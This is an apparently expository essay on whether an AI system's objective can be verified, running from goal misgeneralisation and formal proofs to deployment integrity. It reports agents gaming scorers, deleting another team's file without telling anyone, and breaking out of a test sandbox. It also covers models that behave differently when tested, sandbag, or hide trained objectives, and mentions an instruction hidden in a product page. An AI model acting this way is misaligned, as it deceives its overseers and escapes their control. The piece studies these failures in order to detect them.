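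The training signal correctly rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, so a machine-checked proof of the scoring code would have made no difference. In every training level, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earned the same score, so the score could not favour one goal over the other. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

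An average score can make an agent seem to have learned the right goal when it hasn't. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, and the trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. An agent trained with a newer method turned back for the coin in the same situation.

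More varied training also helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. The researchers knew which two goals they had to separate, but the developer of a shopping assistant would first have to notice, for example, that the best offer in the training conversations nearly always came first in the list.

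### Agents that cheat

The CoinRun agent lost points through its mistake, but agents built on language models often go wrong by earning a good score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

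Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

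These figures do not estimate how often a model cheats in everyday use, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios. They also do not show why a model cheated. The agent that deleted the file may have been pursuing a score or may have failed to check who needed it. Other cases are easier to interpret. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

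The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took banned shortcuts and, when asked afterwards, called this wrong less than half the time. AISI used an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions, and it treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

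A model's cheating rate also depends on its circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". These results make it hard to say what single objective such an agent has.

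### What it would mean to have an objective

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines an agent as rational with respect to a reward function if every action it might take has the highest expected total reward available. But every agent meets this definition for some reward function. If the reward is always zero, all actions are equally good, so even a program that chooses by tossing a coin is rational with respect to it.

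Another approach makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, by measuring how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than random guessing does. Suppose the agent has *n* options each time, and let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the prediction gives to the option *a* it actually chooses. The prediction must give higher probabilities to options that serve the goal better, and within that limit it fits the agent's behaviour as closely as possible. The agent's goal-directedness, in bits per choice, is then the average of

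log₂ *p*(*a*) − log₂(1/*n*).

Suppose Dana's shopping assistant repeatedly chooses between a sponsored record player and an unsponsored one, and picks the sponsored one 90 percent of the time. Random guessing gives each option a probability of 50 percent. If we assume that the assistant favours commission, the best prediction gives the sponsored option a probability of 90 percent, which gains about 0.53 bits per choice on average over guessing. The gain would be 1 bit if the assistant always picked the sponsored one and zero if it picked each half the time. A reward that is always zero gains nothing, because it predicts the choices no better than guessing.

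This number measures how well a goal explains behaviour in the situations observed. It does not show that anything inside the network represents the goal. Two goals that favour the same actions get the same number, as "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" would on the original CoinRun levels. To tell such goals apart, someone has to create a situation in which they conflict.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this by changing what a model believed about its grader, the program or model that scores its work. The researchers trained two copies of the model on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.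 The "grader gap" is the difference between how often the two copies use the style. If the first copy uses it 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The researchers applied the method to successive versions of a model from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap grew as training went on, while comparisons between other authorities, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a tool it needed for its task. Whether a late version kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. Another late version answered 4 when given a request for a random odd number and a stray note showing that a grader rewarded even ones.

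The researchers checked the method on a model that others had deliberately trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model, which is good evidence that the method detects a real tendency. However, the method tests for only one suspected objective at a time, and it does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

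### Many rewards, one behaviour

Even if an agent always acts optimally under some reward, we cannot tell from its behaviour which reward that is. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change how policies rank, and neither does adding a bonus that the agent always has to give back. If Dana's assistant gains 5 points whenever it opens a product page and loses 5 whenever it closes one, every session that ends with all pages closed has the same total as before. Brown and colleagues note that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy.

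These differences are harmless because they never change what the assistant should do. Other differences matter only when circumstances change. An assistant that seeks quality and one that seeks commission would both recommend the best record player as long as it also paid the highest commission. Watching them for a year under that condition would not tell them apart, but they would disagree as soon as a worse record player paid more. If the assistant may also make mistakes in pursuing its goal, even more reward functions fit its behaviour, for the same reason that people's choices alone do not reveal their preferences.

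### Tests that a model can recognise

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) analyses a model that can respond to any clue correlated with an evaluation. The analysis does not require the model to represent what the clue means. Santos-Grueiro proves that if two models behave identically across a finite set of test interactions, given the clues present during the evaluation, but differ elsewhere, no test based on the evaluation's results can tell them apart.

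The probability of any record of an evaluation is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's replies, averaged over the clues. These probabilities are the same for both models, so each possible record is as likely for one model as for the other. Repeating the evaluation gives more data, but the data still cannot be used to distinguish the two models.

The theorem assumes that such a pair of models exists, so its practical importance depends on whether training can produce one. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt clearly signals an evaluation and to behave differently in equivalent contexts without the signal. This shows that training can produce such models, but not that they are common. Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result.

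The clue could be accidental. For example, an agent has to cross a 10-by-10 grid that contains deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time once the agent is in use. An agent could take the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. It would pass every test, just like an agent that always avoids lava.

Testers can limit the problem by making tests resemble real use. Let *I* be the information, in bits, that the model's observations give about whether it is in a test, assuming tests and real use are equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2*I*). If *I* is 0.02, the difference is at most 0.2, so an action that never occurs in tests could still occur up to 20 percent of the time in real use. If the observations fully reveal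 the setting, *I* is 1 and the bound is above 1, so it rules out nothing.

The theorem concerns evidence from behaviour. A proof about a network's weights can cover inputs that no tester tried, so it could in principle distinguish the two agents on the grid. But nobody has such a proof for the objective of a full-sized language model. A model can also, in theory, have hidden behaviour that no efficient test can detect.

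### A driving test for values

Brown and colleagues come closest to verifying an objective. They wanted a short test, like a driving test, that any robot could take and that only robots with the right values would pass. Both the human and the robot have a reward function of the form

*R*(*s*) = *w*₁*φ*₁(*s*) + … + *w*ₖ*φ*ₖ(*s*).

The features *φ* describe a state *s*, for example by its price and quality, and the weights *w* give the importance of each feature. The human and the robot share the features but may have different weights. The robot counts as aligned if every policy that is best under its own weights *w*′ is also best under the human's weights *w*.

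To find the weights that count as aligned, take any state *s*, an action *a* that is best for the human there, and an action *b* that is not. Let Φ(*s*, *a*) be the expected total of each feature if the robot takes action *a* and then follows the human's best policy, with later states counting for less. The robot's weights must satisfy

*w*′ · (Φ(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*, *b*)) > 0

for every such combination. The dot means that one multiplies each weight by the matching difference and adds the results. Each condition excludes all weights on one side of a flat boundary. The region that remains is the aligned reward polytope, and Brown and colleagues prove that a rational robot with weights in this region is aligned. The inequality has to be strict, because otherwise a robot with all its weights at zero would pass, although it might do anything.

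With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many conditions, and many are redundant. Suppose Dana gives an offer 1 point for every $10 it saves her and 2 points for each grade of quality, so her weights are (1, 2). Two questions are enough to narrow down her assistant's weights.

| Question | Better offer for Dana | Worse offer for Dana | What the right answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
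| A | Saves $50, quality 2 (9 points) | Saves $20, quality 3 (8 points) | *w*′₂ < 3*w*′₁ |
| B | Saves $10, quality 3 (7 points) | Saves $40, quality 1 (6 points) | *w*′₂ > 1.5*w*′₁ |

An assistant that picks the better offer both times must value a grade of quality between 1.5 and 3 times as much as $10 saved. Weights of (1, 2) pass, as do (10, 20), which lead to the same choices. Weights of (1, 4) fail question A, and weights of (1, 1) fail question B. Suppose Dana must then choose between saving $50 at quality 1, worth 7 points to her, and saving $10 at quality 5, worth 11. The assistant will pick the second offer as long as *w*′₂ is greater than *w*′₁, which already follows from its correct answer to question B. The tester can therefore predict this choice without asking.

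A tester could read the robot's weights directly, or calculate them from the rewards it assigns to at most *k* suitable states, instead of asking about preferences. Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built test environments are enough to check a rational robot's alignment, to within a chosen margin, across infinitely many environments with the same states and human reward function. The tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's entire best policy in both test environments.

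In experiments on simulated grids, the tests based on the weights or on answers to preference questions were always right. For one grid with an island and water, two preference questions were enough. Brown and colleagues then used a driving simulator, where the tester had to learn the human's values from her preferences between pairs of trajectories. With a simulated human, the best tests were 100 percent accurate, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was 72 percent accurate.

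The guarantee depends on the shared features. Suppose the marketplace's assistant has Dana's weights for savings and quality but adds 6 points for any offer that pays a commission. It would pass the test in the table if none of those offers paid a commission, yet it would prefer a sponsored offer worth 4 points to Dana over an unsponsored one worth 9. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as necessary, that robots can learn to detect when a feature is missing, and that an approximate test can still be useful, but a tester who never thinks of commissions will not ask about them.

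The proof also assumes that the robot is rational with respect to a reward of this form and that its answers reflect that reward. An assistant that recognised the test could answer as Dana would and then act differently. Observing its actions would not allow exact verification either, because an agent that chooses partly at random may act differently the next time it is in the same state. Nobody has shown that a trained language model has a fixed set of reward weights. Vaid's agents changed their behaviour after seeing a teammate cheat, so any reward that explained their choices would need features describing what their teammates had done.

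### Searching for hidden objectives

Auditors can also look for an objective without assuming that it has a particular mathematical form. Researchers test how well this works by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking people who do not know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams in a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues found a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring system. In another 2025 study, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

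Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and the researchers varied its other tools.

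| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Access to a model's internals did not reliably help. The honesty tool often made models confess to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. Other tools for examining internal activity helped with some models, but the best text-only tools did better. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, but having the model write the user's messages did, because it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

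Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. On the models that were hardest to audit, the agent succeeded 22.2 percent of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger investigator would probably do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours instilled by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training.

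Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audits in a similar way. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the three models to hide the sabotage, and five models are too few for a reliable estimate of the error rate.

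Asking a model about its objective can mislead in both directions. Sheshadri and colleagues' models concealed real behaviours. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions, including one about whether it had a hidden objective.

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective unless auditors know how often such audits find a hidden objective when there is one. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden objective and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58 percent of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5 percent. If it finds only 22 percent, the chance is still about 8 percent.

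## What the impossibility theorems rule out

An audit can miss a hidden objective, so a proof that covered every input would be much better evidence for P3, the premise that the trained system satisfies the specification. Some researchers argue that the theory of computation makes such proofs impossible. Großmann cites several theorems about the difficulty of verification to argue that alignment is not solvable, though he accepts that they describe worst cases and don't make every restricted system hard to verify. How far these theorems threaten P3 depends on what each one covers.

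### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No tool can always determine whether a program would ever empty Omar's bank account. If one could, someone could take any program *M* that doesn't touch the account, add an instruction to empty the account when *M* finishes, and use the tool to check the combined program. That program empties the account exactly if *M* finishes, so the tool would determine whether *M* finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite, looping forever if the algorithm predicted that it would finish and stopping if not.

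In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no general procedure can certify advanced AI, but notes that the theorem applies only to a program's behaviour. An algorithm can decide whether a program's text is short, for example. The theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory.

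The theorem also does not rule out proofs about a particular program, such as insertion sort or the seL4 kernel. Programmers can structure a program to make a proof possible, but a tool that decides every program must also handle programs written to defeat it. A verifier can avoid this problem by leaving some programs undecided, which makes it incomplete, though it can still be sound.

Gumbau Mezquita also invokes Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some true statements cannot be proved in any given consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic. Some safe programs therefore cannot be proved safe in a given system. A developer who cannot prove such a program safe can try to write a different one that does the same job.

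### The cost of checking a network

A ReLU network always finishes computing, and an algorithm with enough time can always determine whether its outputs have the usual properties. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proves that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here is an input that breaks the property. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A quick method for solving any NP-complete problem would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP.

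Networks are this hard to verify because they can encode logic puzzles. Suppose a puzzle has many switches, each off (0) or on (1), and rules such as "switch 1 is on, switch 2 is on, or switch 3 is off". The unit ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₁ − *x*₂) outputs 1 if the switches break this rule and 0 if they keep it. The network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the network includes a term ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each switch, which is zero if *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network outputs the sum of these terms, which is zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Proving that the output is always above zero therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

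Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that the reachability problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer of units and a simple specification. Their extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also closes a gap in an earlier argument that the problem belongs to NP.

Computer scientists call the switch puzzle 3-SAT. Many of them assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve the hardest puzzles grows exponentially with the number of switches. That hypothesis is false, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. Estimates of the cost of verification that relied on the hypothesis have lost that support. NP-completeness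 never depended on it, and whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem in NP has a fast method, is still open. The result also provides no practical shortcut for every hard problem, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

Network verifiers have gained nothing from the algorithm so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that it tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Szeider also compared the Lean statement of the result with what OpenAI meant to prove and found it correct, though its bound was weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper.

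Transformers, the networks behind language models, can be harder still to verify if their inputs may have any length. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified kind in which each position in the text attends to exactly one other position. They prove that two problems are EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers: deciding whether one accepts any text at all, and deciding whether two accept the same texts. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. This rules out a fast general method even if P equals NP.

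Verification is this hard because a fairly small transformer of this kind can count to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, so it may react only to texts at least that long. For *N* = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ tokens. No user will ever send such a text, and a real model couldn't read it. If the specification covers only texts that fit into a model's context window, anyone can check a supposed counterexample by running the model on it, and the problem is in NP again. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that can't count so high and are therefore easier to verify.

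### Testing from outside and reading the parameters

Ayushi Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) combines results like these into a trilemma. No procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable (fast in the sense above) all at once, though any two are possible together. Exact solvers are not tractable, tools that calculate bounds are not complete, and test scores are not sound.

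Part of the argument is that a sound and complete verifier would solve an NP-complete problem, so it can't be fast unless P equals NP. Rice's theorem rules out this kind of verifier altogether for systems that can run any program, but Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not such systems, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision.

The other part concerns evidence, because a fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system may agree on all of them. A sound verifier must then reject both systems, so it isn't complete. Santos-Grueiro makes a similar argument about models that behave identically in every test.

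Agarwal gives the example of systems with one parameter *θ* between 0 and 1. Each system outputs 1 for inputs above *θ* and 0 for all others, and counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. The systems with *θ* = 0.04 and *θ* = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers. A tester whose queries all fall outside that range can't tell them apart, however much computing power she has.

But a verifier that has the system's parameters can read *θ* and compare it with 0.05. This takes one step and always gives the right answer, so all three properties are possible together for these systems. Even a tester who can only send queries could try the input 0.05, on which the first system outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The only aligned system she would wrongly reject has *θ* exactly 0.05. Agarwal's proof of a minimum error rate for such testers sets the limit for alignment only after the tester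 has chosen her queries.

The argument about evidence therefore limits black-box testing, in which the tester sees only outputs, more than it limits proof. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs because it uses the structure of the system. In the two-unit network, for example, two cases covered every input between 0 and 1. Agarwal maintains that the limit on evidence would remain even if P equalled NP. But if it did, a verifier that read the weights of a ReLU network could check the network's properties exactly and quickly.

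Agarwal's experiment has the same weakness. A network with two inputs and 32 hidden units learned to output at least 0.5 across a square of inputs. A verifier based on simple ranges certified regions covering up to 49 percent of the square and was inconclusive for those covering 64 percent or more. It failed because its bounds were loose, not because it had too few queries. The 32 units divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each, so an exact verifier could settle the question with a few hundred small calculations.

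If P and NP differ, the trilemma still holds for ReLU networks in general, because NP-completeness is enough to establish it. The argument about evidence also matters to customers and regulators who can only query a closed product. If a shopping assistant misbehaves only after one secret phrase, they are unlikely to discover this with any practical number of queries. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state which of the three properties it gives up and which inputs it covers, which is good advice for both proofs and tests.

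### Why every rulebook leaves something out

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that a gatekeeper checking programs written by an AI still faces limits, even though it can read the code and take as long as it needs. The gatekeeper has one finite rulebook for approving programs and another for rejecting them, and every verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows which programs such rulebooks can fully cover.

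| Rule for programs | Every violation | Every compliant program |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

To prove that a program performs a forbidden action, it is enough to identify the step at which it does so. Proving that it never performs the action is harder, because a program that has complied so far might still violate the rule later. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and empty its user's account if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but that doesn't prove the program safe, because there could be a larger one.

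The earlier rule against hidden payments resembles the rule about secrets, with the marketplace's commercial deals as the secret. The rule is easier to check for a ranking program that always finishes, because one can run it with and without the deals and compare the results. If the program might never finish, two runs that have published the same text so far may still differ later, and a run that has published less may only be slower.

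A sound rulebook can certify many safe programs, but the theorem implies that there are always some it can't certify. Pérez-Acle shows how to build one. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and empties the account if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't certify this program, so the search never ends and the program is safe. Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can work this out and add the program to a larger rulebook, but the same method then produces a safe program that the larger rulebook can't certify.

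A time limit makes every such question decidable. If programs may run for at most *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for *T* steps and see what happens. But a much faster checker must misjudge some programs or leave them undecided, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

Ordinary programs rarely cause this problem. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. An 8-step test wrongly passed 30 percent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a 128-step test caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. These figures are reassuring only about accidents, because an AI trying to get past a gatekeeper would not write programs at random.

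In practice, the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to the Linux kernel, works this way. It accepts only the extensions it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

### Building systems that someone can verify

Omohundro gives a similar answer to people who cite the halting problem, Turing's question of whether a program ever finishes. He says engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design their own systems to be verifiable. They must then give up designs they can't prove safe, however well those designs work.

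*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building only systems that are certain to stop. It assumes that someone has written a judge, a program that approves or rejects any output for a given input. If a system always stops and its inputs have a fixed length, a verifier could try every input and run the judge on each output. Whether the judge would approve every output is therefore decidable, but checking them all is infeasible in practice, since there are about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ possible 100-character messages at 8 bits per character.

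As a practical alternative, the researchers propose running the judge on each output as it appears. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is known to approve. Everything the user sees then passes the judge, whatever the network does. This takes extra computation and replaces some useful answers with stock ones. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and a judge that recognises disloyal advice is as hard to write as the specification in P1.

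Agents can break the guarantee of stopping because they call a model in a loop. Each call stops, but the loop may not, so the judge might never receive a final output. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps, which leaves any longer task unfinished. They stress that a guaranteed stop makes a system's alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned.

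Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could check one fixed, finite machine in principle, but objects that no algorithm can check a property across all possible finite machines. There is also no algorithm that can predict, for every system, whether a safety property will still hold after the system next modifies itself. But both results are about all systems, so a developer could still let a particular system install a new version only if it comes with a proof that the new version meets the specification. The system would then have to forgo any improvement that nobody could prove safe.

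### Asking for a proof with each output

The same idea works for single outputs. Omohundro's gatekeeper, for example, allows an action only if the AI supplies a proof that passes a simple checker. The checker never has to decide anything about programs in general.

The checker has to refuse every output that lacks a proof, including safe ones. Proofs can also be very long. In the puzzle network, a solution to the puzzle is a short proof that the output reaches zero, but nobody knows whether every unsolvable puzzle has a short proof that it is unsolvable. Long proofs are less of an obstacle now that AI can write them.

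The AI can still choose among the outputs it can prove acceptable. If the specification requires only a record player for less than $500, the AI can prove that a $425 offer and a $450 offer both meet it, then submit the one that pays a commission.

### Writing down what a network has learned

Tegmark proposes in *Provably Safe AI* that people deploy code derived from their most powerful networks, and never the networks themselves. A network would learn how to do a task, and AI would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof that the code meets a specification. He compares this to asking an expert who has invented a way to steer a rocket to write the method as a program that others can verify, instead of putting the expert at the controls.

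*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports success rates from 27 percent in Lean to 82 percent in Dafny for writing both the code and the proof from a given specification. On one set of 157 tasks, the best single model solved 76 percent in Dafny and 31 percent in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Trying several models helps, since the nine models together solved 87 percent in Dafny and 47 percent in Verus, counting a task as solved if any of them solved it.

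Tegmark also reports that success rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year on an easier task, in which the code and the specification already exist and the model adds the hints that the verifier needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96 percent counts every problem that any of the models solved, while the best single model solved about 89 percent. AI systems have since completed much larger proofs, such as those for libsignal.

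None of these benchmarks measures how much of a network's knowledge can be turned into code. Tegmark notes that cats can't write down any of their knowledge as code and that people can write down a modest fraction of theirs. He conjectures that the fraction grows with intelligence, but gives no measurements for networks. The approach works best where someone can write the specification first, as with a program that finds the lowest price. But a network may also have learned to recognise from a few vague sentences which record player Dana would enjoy, and nobody has shown how to turn that ability into verified code without losing much of its usefulness.

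## Whether the system in use is the one that was proved

A proof about a network or a program applies to one exact version of it. P4 is the premise that people are using that version, and it can be false even if the theorem is true. When Dana opens the shopping assistant, she sees a text box, which could be connected to any model with any instructions.

### What can change between proof and use

Suppose the marketplace proves on Monday that commissions never affect how its assistant ranks products. By Friday, any of these parts could be different.

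| Part | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Weights | An engineer trains the model further on last week's sales |
| System prompt | The marketplace adds an instruction to favour partner sellers |
| Tools | The price-search tool stops returning some rivals' offers |
| Retrieved documents | A seller hides an instruction to the assistant in a product page |
| Updates | The model's developer puts a new model behind the old name |
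| Hardware and precision | The marketplace moves to cheaper chips and rounds the weights |

Riedl and Desai point out that an agent's objective may come partly from its developer and partly from its user, so it is not settled when training ends.

A system that was proved to meet a condition can fail it once its weights are rounded. In the earlier test of the assistant's values, it had to value a grade of quality between 1.5 and 3 times as much as $10 saved. Weights of 0.8 for savings and 1.3 for quality meet this condition. If the marketplace rounds both to whole numbers to save memory, they become 1 and 1, and the assistant fails the test. Rounding in real systems is less crude, but they have billions of weights, so it could still make them fail.

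The choice of chip matters because computers also round during calculations, and different chips may add numbers in different orders. In a common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, and so does adding another 1. But if the chip adds the two 1s first, the total is 2,050. If the assistant shows only products that score above 2,048, it would show a product scored by this sum on some chips and not on others. A proof can allow for every order of addition, but its bounds then become looser.

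### An instruction outside the proof

Let *M*(*s*, *u*) be the model's reply to a user's message *u* when the system prompt is *s*. If the prompt on Monday was *s*₀, the marketplace's theorem is:

For every *u*, *M*(*s*₀, *u*) meets the specification.

On Friday, the marketplace secretly changes the prompt to *s*₁, which favours partner sellers. The weights are the same and the theorem is still true, but it gives Dana no information about *M*(*s*₁, *u*). A secret instruction could not break the rule if the marketplace had proved something stronger:

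For every *s* and every *u*, *M*(*s*, *u*) meets the specification.

For many models, that statement would be false. In the flight-booking experiment, encouragement in the system prompt was enough to sway most models. Testing can't establish that the statement is true, because a model with 100,000 possible tokens can receive 10²⁵⁰ different instructions of 50 tokens. The specification must also allow legitimate instructions, such as "answer in French", since operators write system prompts to change what the assistant does.

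The marketplace could instead let a small program rank the products using only Dana's request and the catalogue. If the program never receives the system prompt, the prompt's instructions can't affect the ranking, and this is much easier to prove than anything about the model. But the model would still describe the products, and a secret instruction could make it praise the sponsored one.

Another option is to treat the prompt as part of the system, so that the theorem covers the model together with *s*₀. Dana then needs evidence that this combination produced her answer, and three techniques could supply some of it.

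### Publishing a fingerprint

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint for a file of any size. Changing the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint, and the method is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint.

1. The people who write the proof calculate the fingerprints of everything it covers, such as the weights, the system prompt and the code for the tools, and include them in the certificate.
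2. The marketplace publishes the certificate.
3. Anyone who has the files calculates the fingerprints again and compares them.

Someone who runs an open model on her own computer learns from this that her copy is the one in the proof, if she trusts the fingerprint method and her computer. Dana learns much less, because the marketplace runs the model on its servers. It could publish the verified assistant's fingerprint but run a different assistant, so she still has to trust the marketplace.

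Fingerprinting a model takes little time. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A computer that processes one gigabyte per second would need 140 seconds to fingerprint each new version, and no extra time for each answer the model gives.

The marketplace can also use a fingerprint to commit to a prompt without revealing it. It adds random characters to the prompt, so that nobody can check a guess at the text against the fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint of the result. If Dana later complains, a court can demand the full text and check that it matches. The marketplace can't then substitute an innocent prompt for the original, although the court would still need evidence that the marketplace was using the original.

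An auditor with all the files could rerun logged conversations and compare the answers to check whether the system in use is the one that was proved. The log must include the random numbers used to pick tokens, and every rounding step must come out the same. A commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term Low-Trust AI Compute* warns that a single unpredictable component prevents an exact replay. It could be in a mathematical library, the communication between chips or the compiler's automatic tuning, and any software update could introduce one unnoticed. The commenter accepts that engineers have made a single model's answers repeatable, but thinks it would be extremely difficult to keep them repeatable permanently across a whole fleet of machines.

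In *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (2026), Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues propose building models from basic operations that can be reproduced bit for bit. Until whole systems work this way, an auditor whose answer differs from the marketplace's can't be sure whether the marketplace swapped the model or a chip rounded differently.

### Attestation by secure hardware

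Attestation is evidence, usually cryptographic, of which program or model is running on a machine. It could work like this for Dana:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes what others need to check its signatures.
2. When the marketplace's server starts, the secure hardware records a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it.
3. Dana's phone sends the server a new random number. The chip signs this number, the fingerprints and an encryption key whose secret half never leaves the protected part of the machine. The random number prevents the marketplace from reusing an old report.
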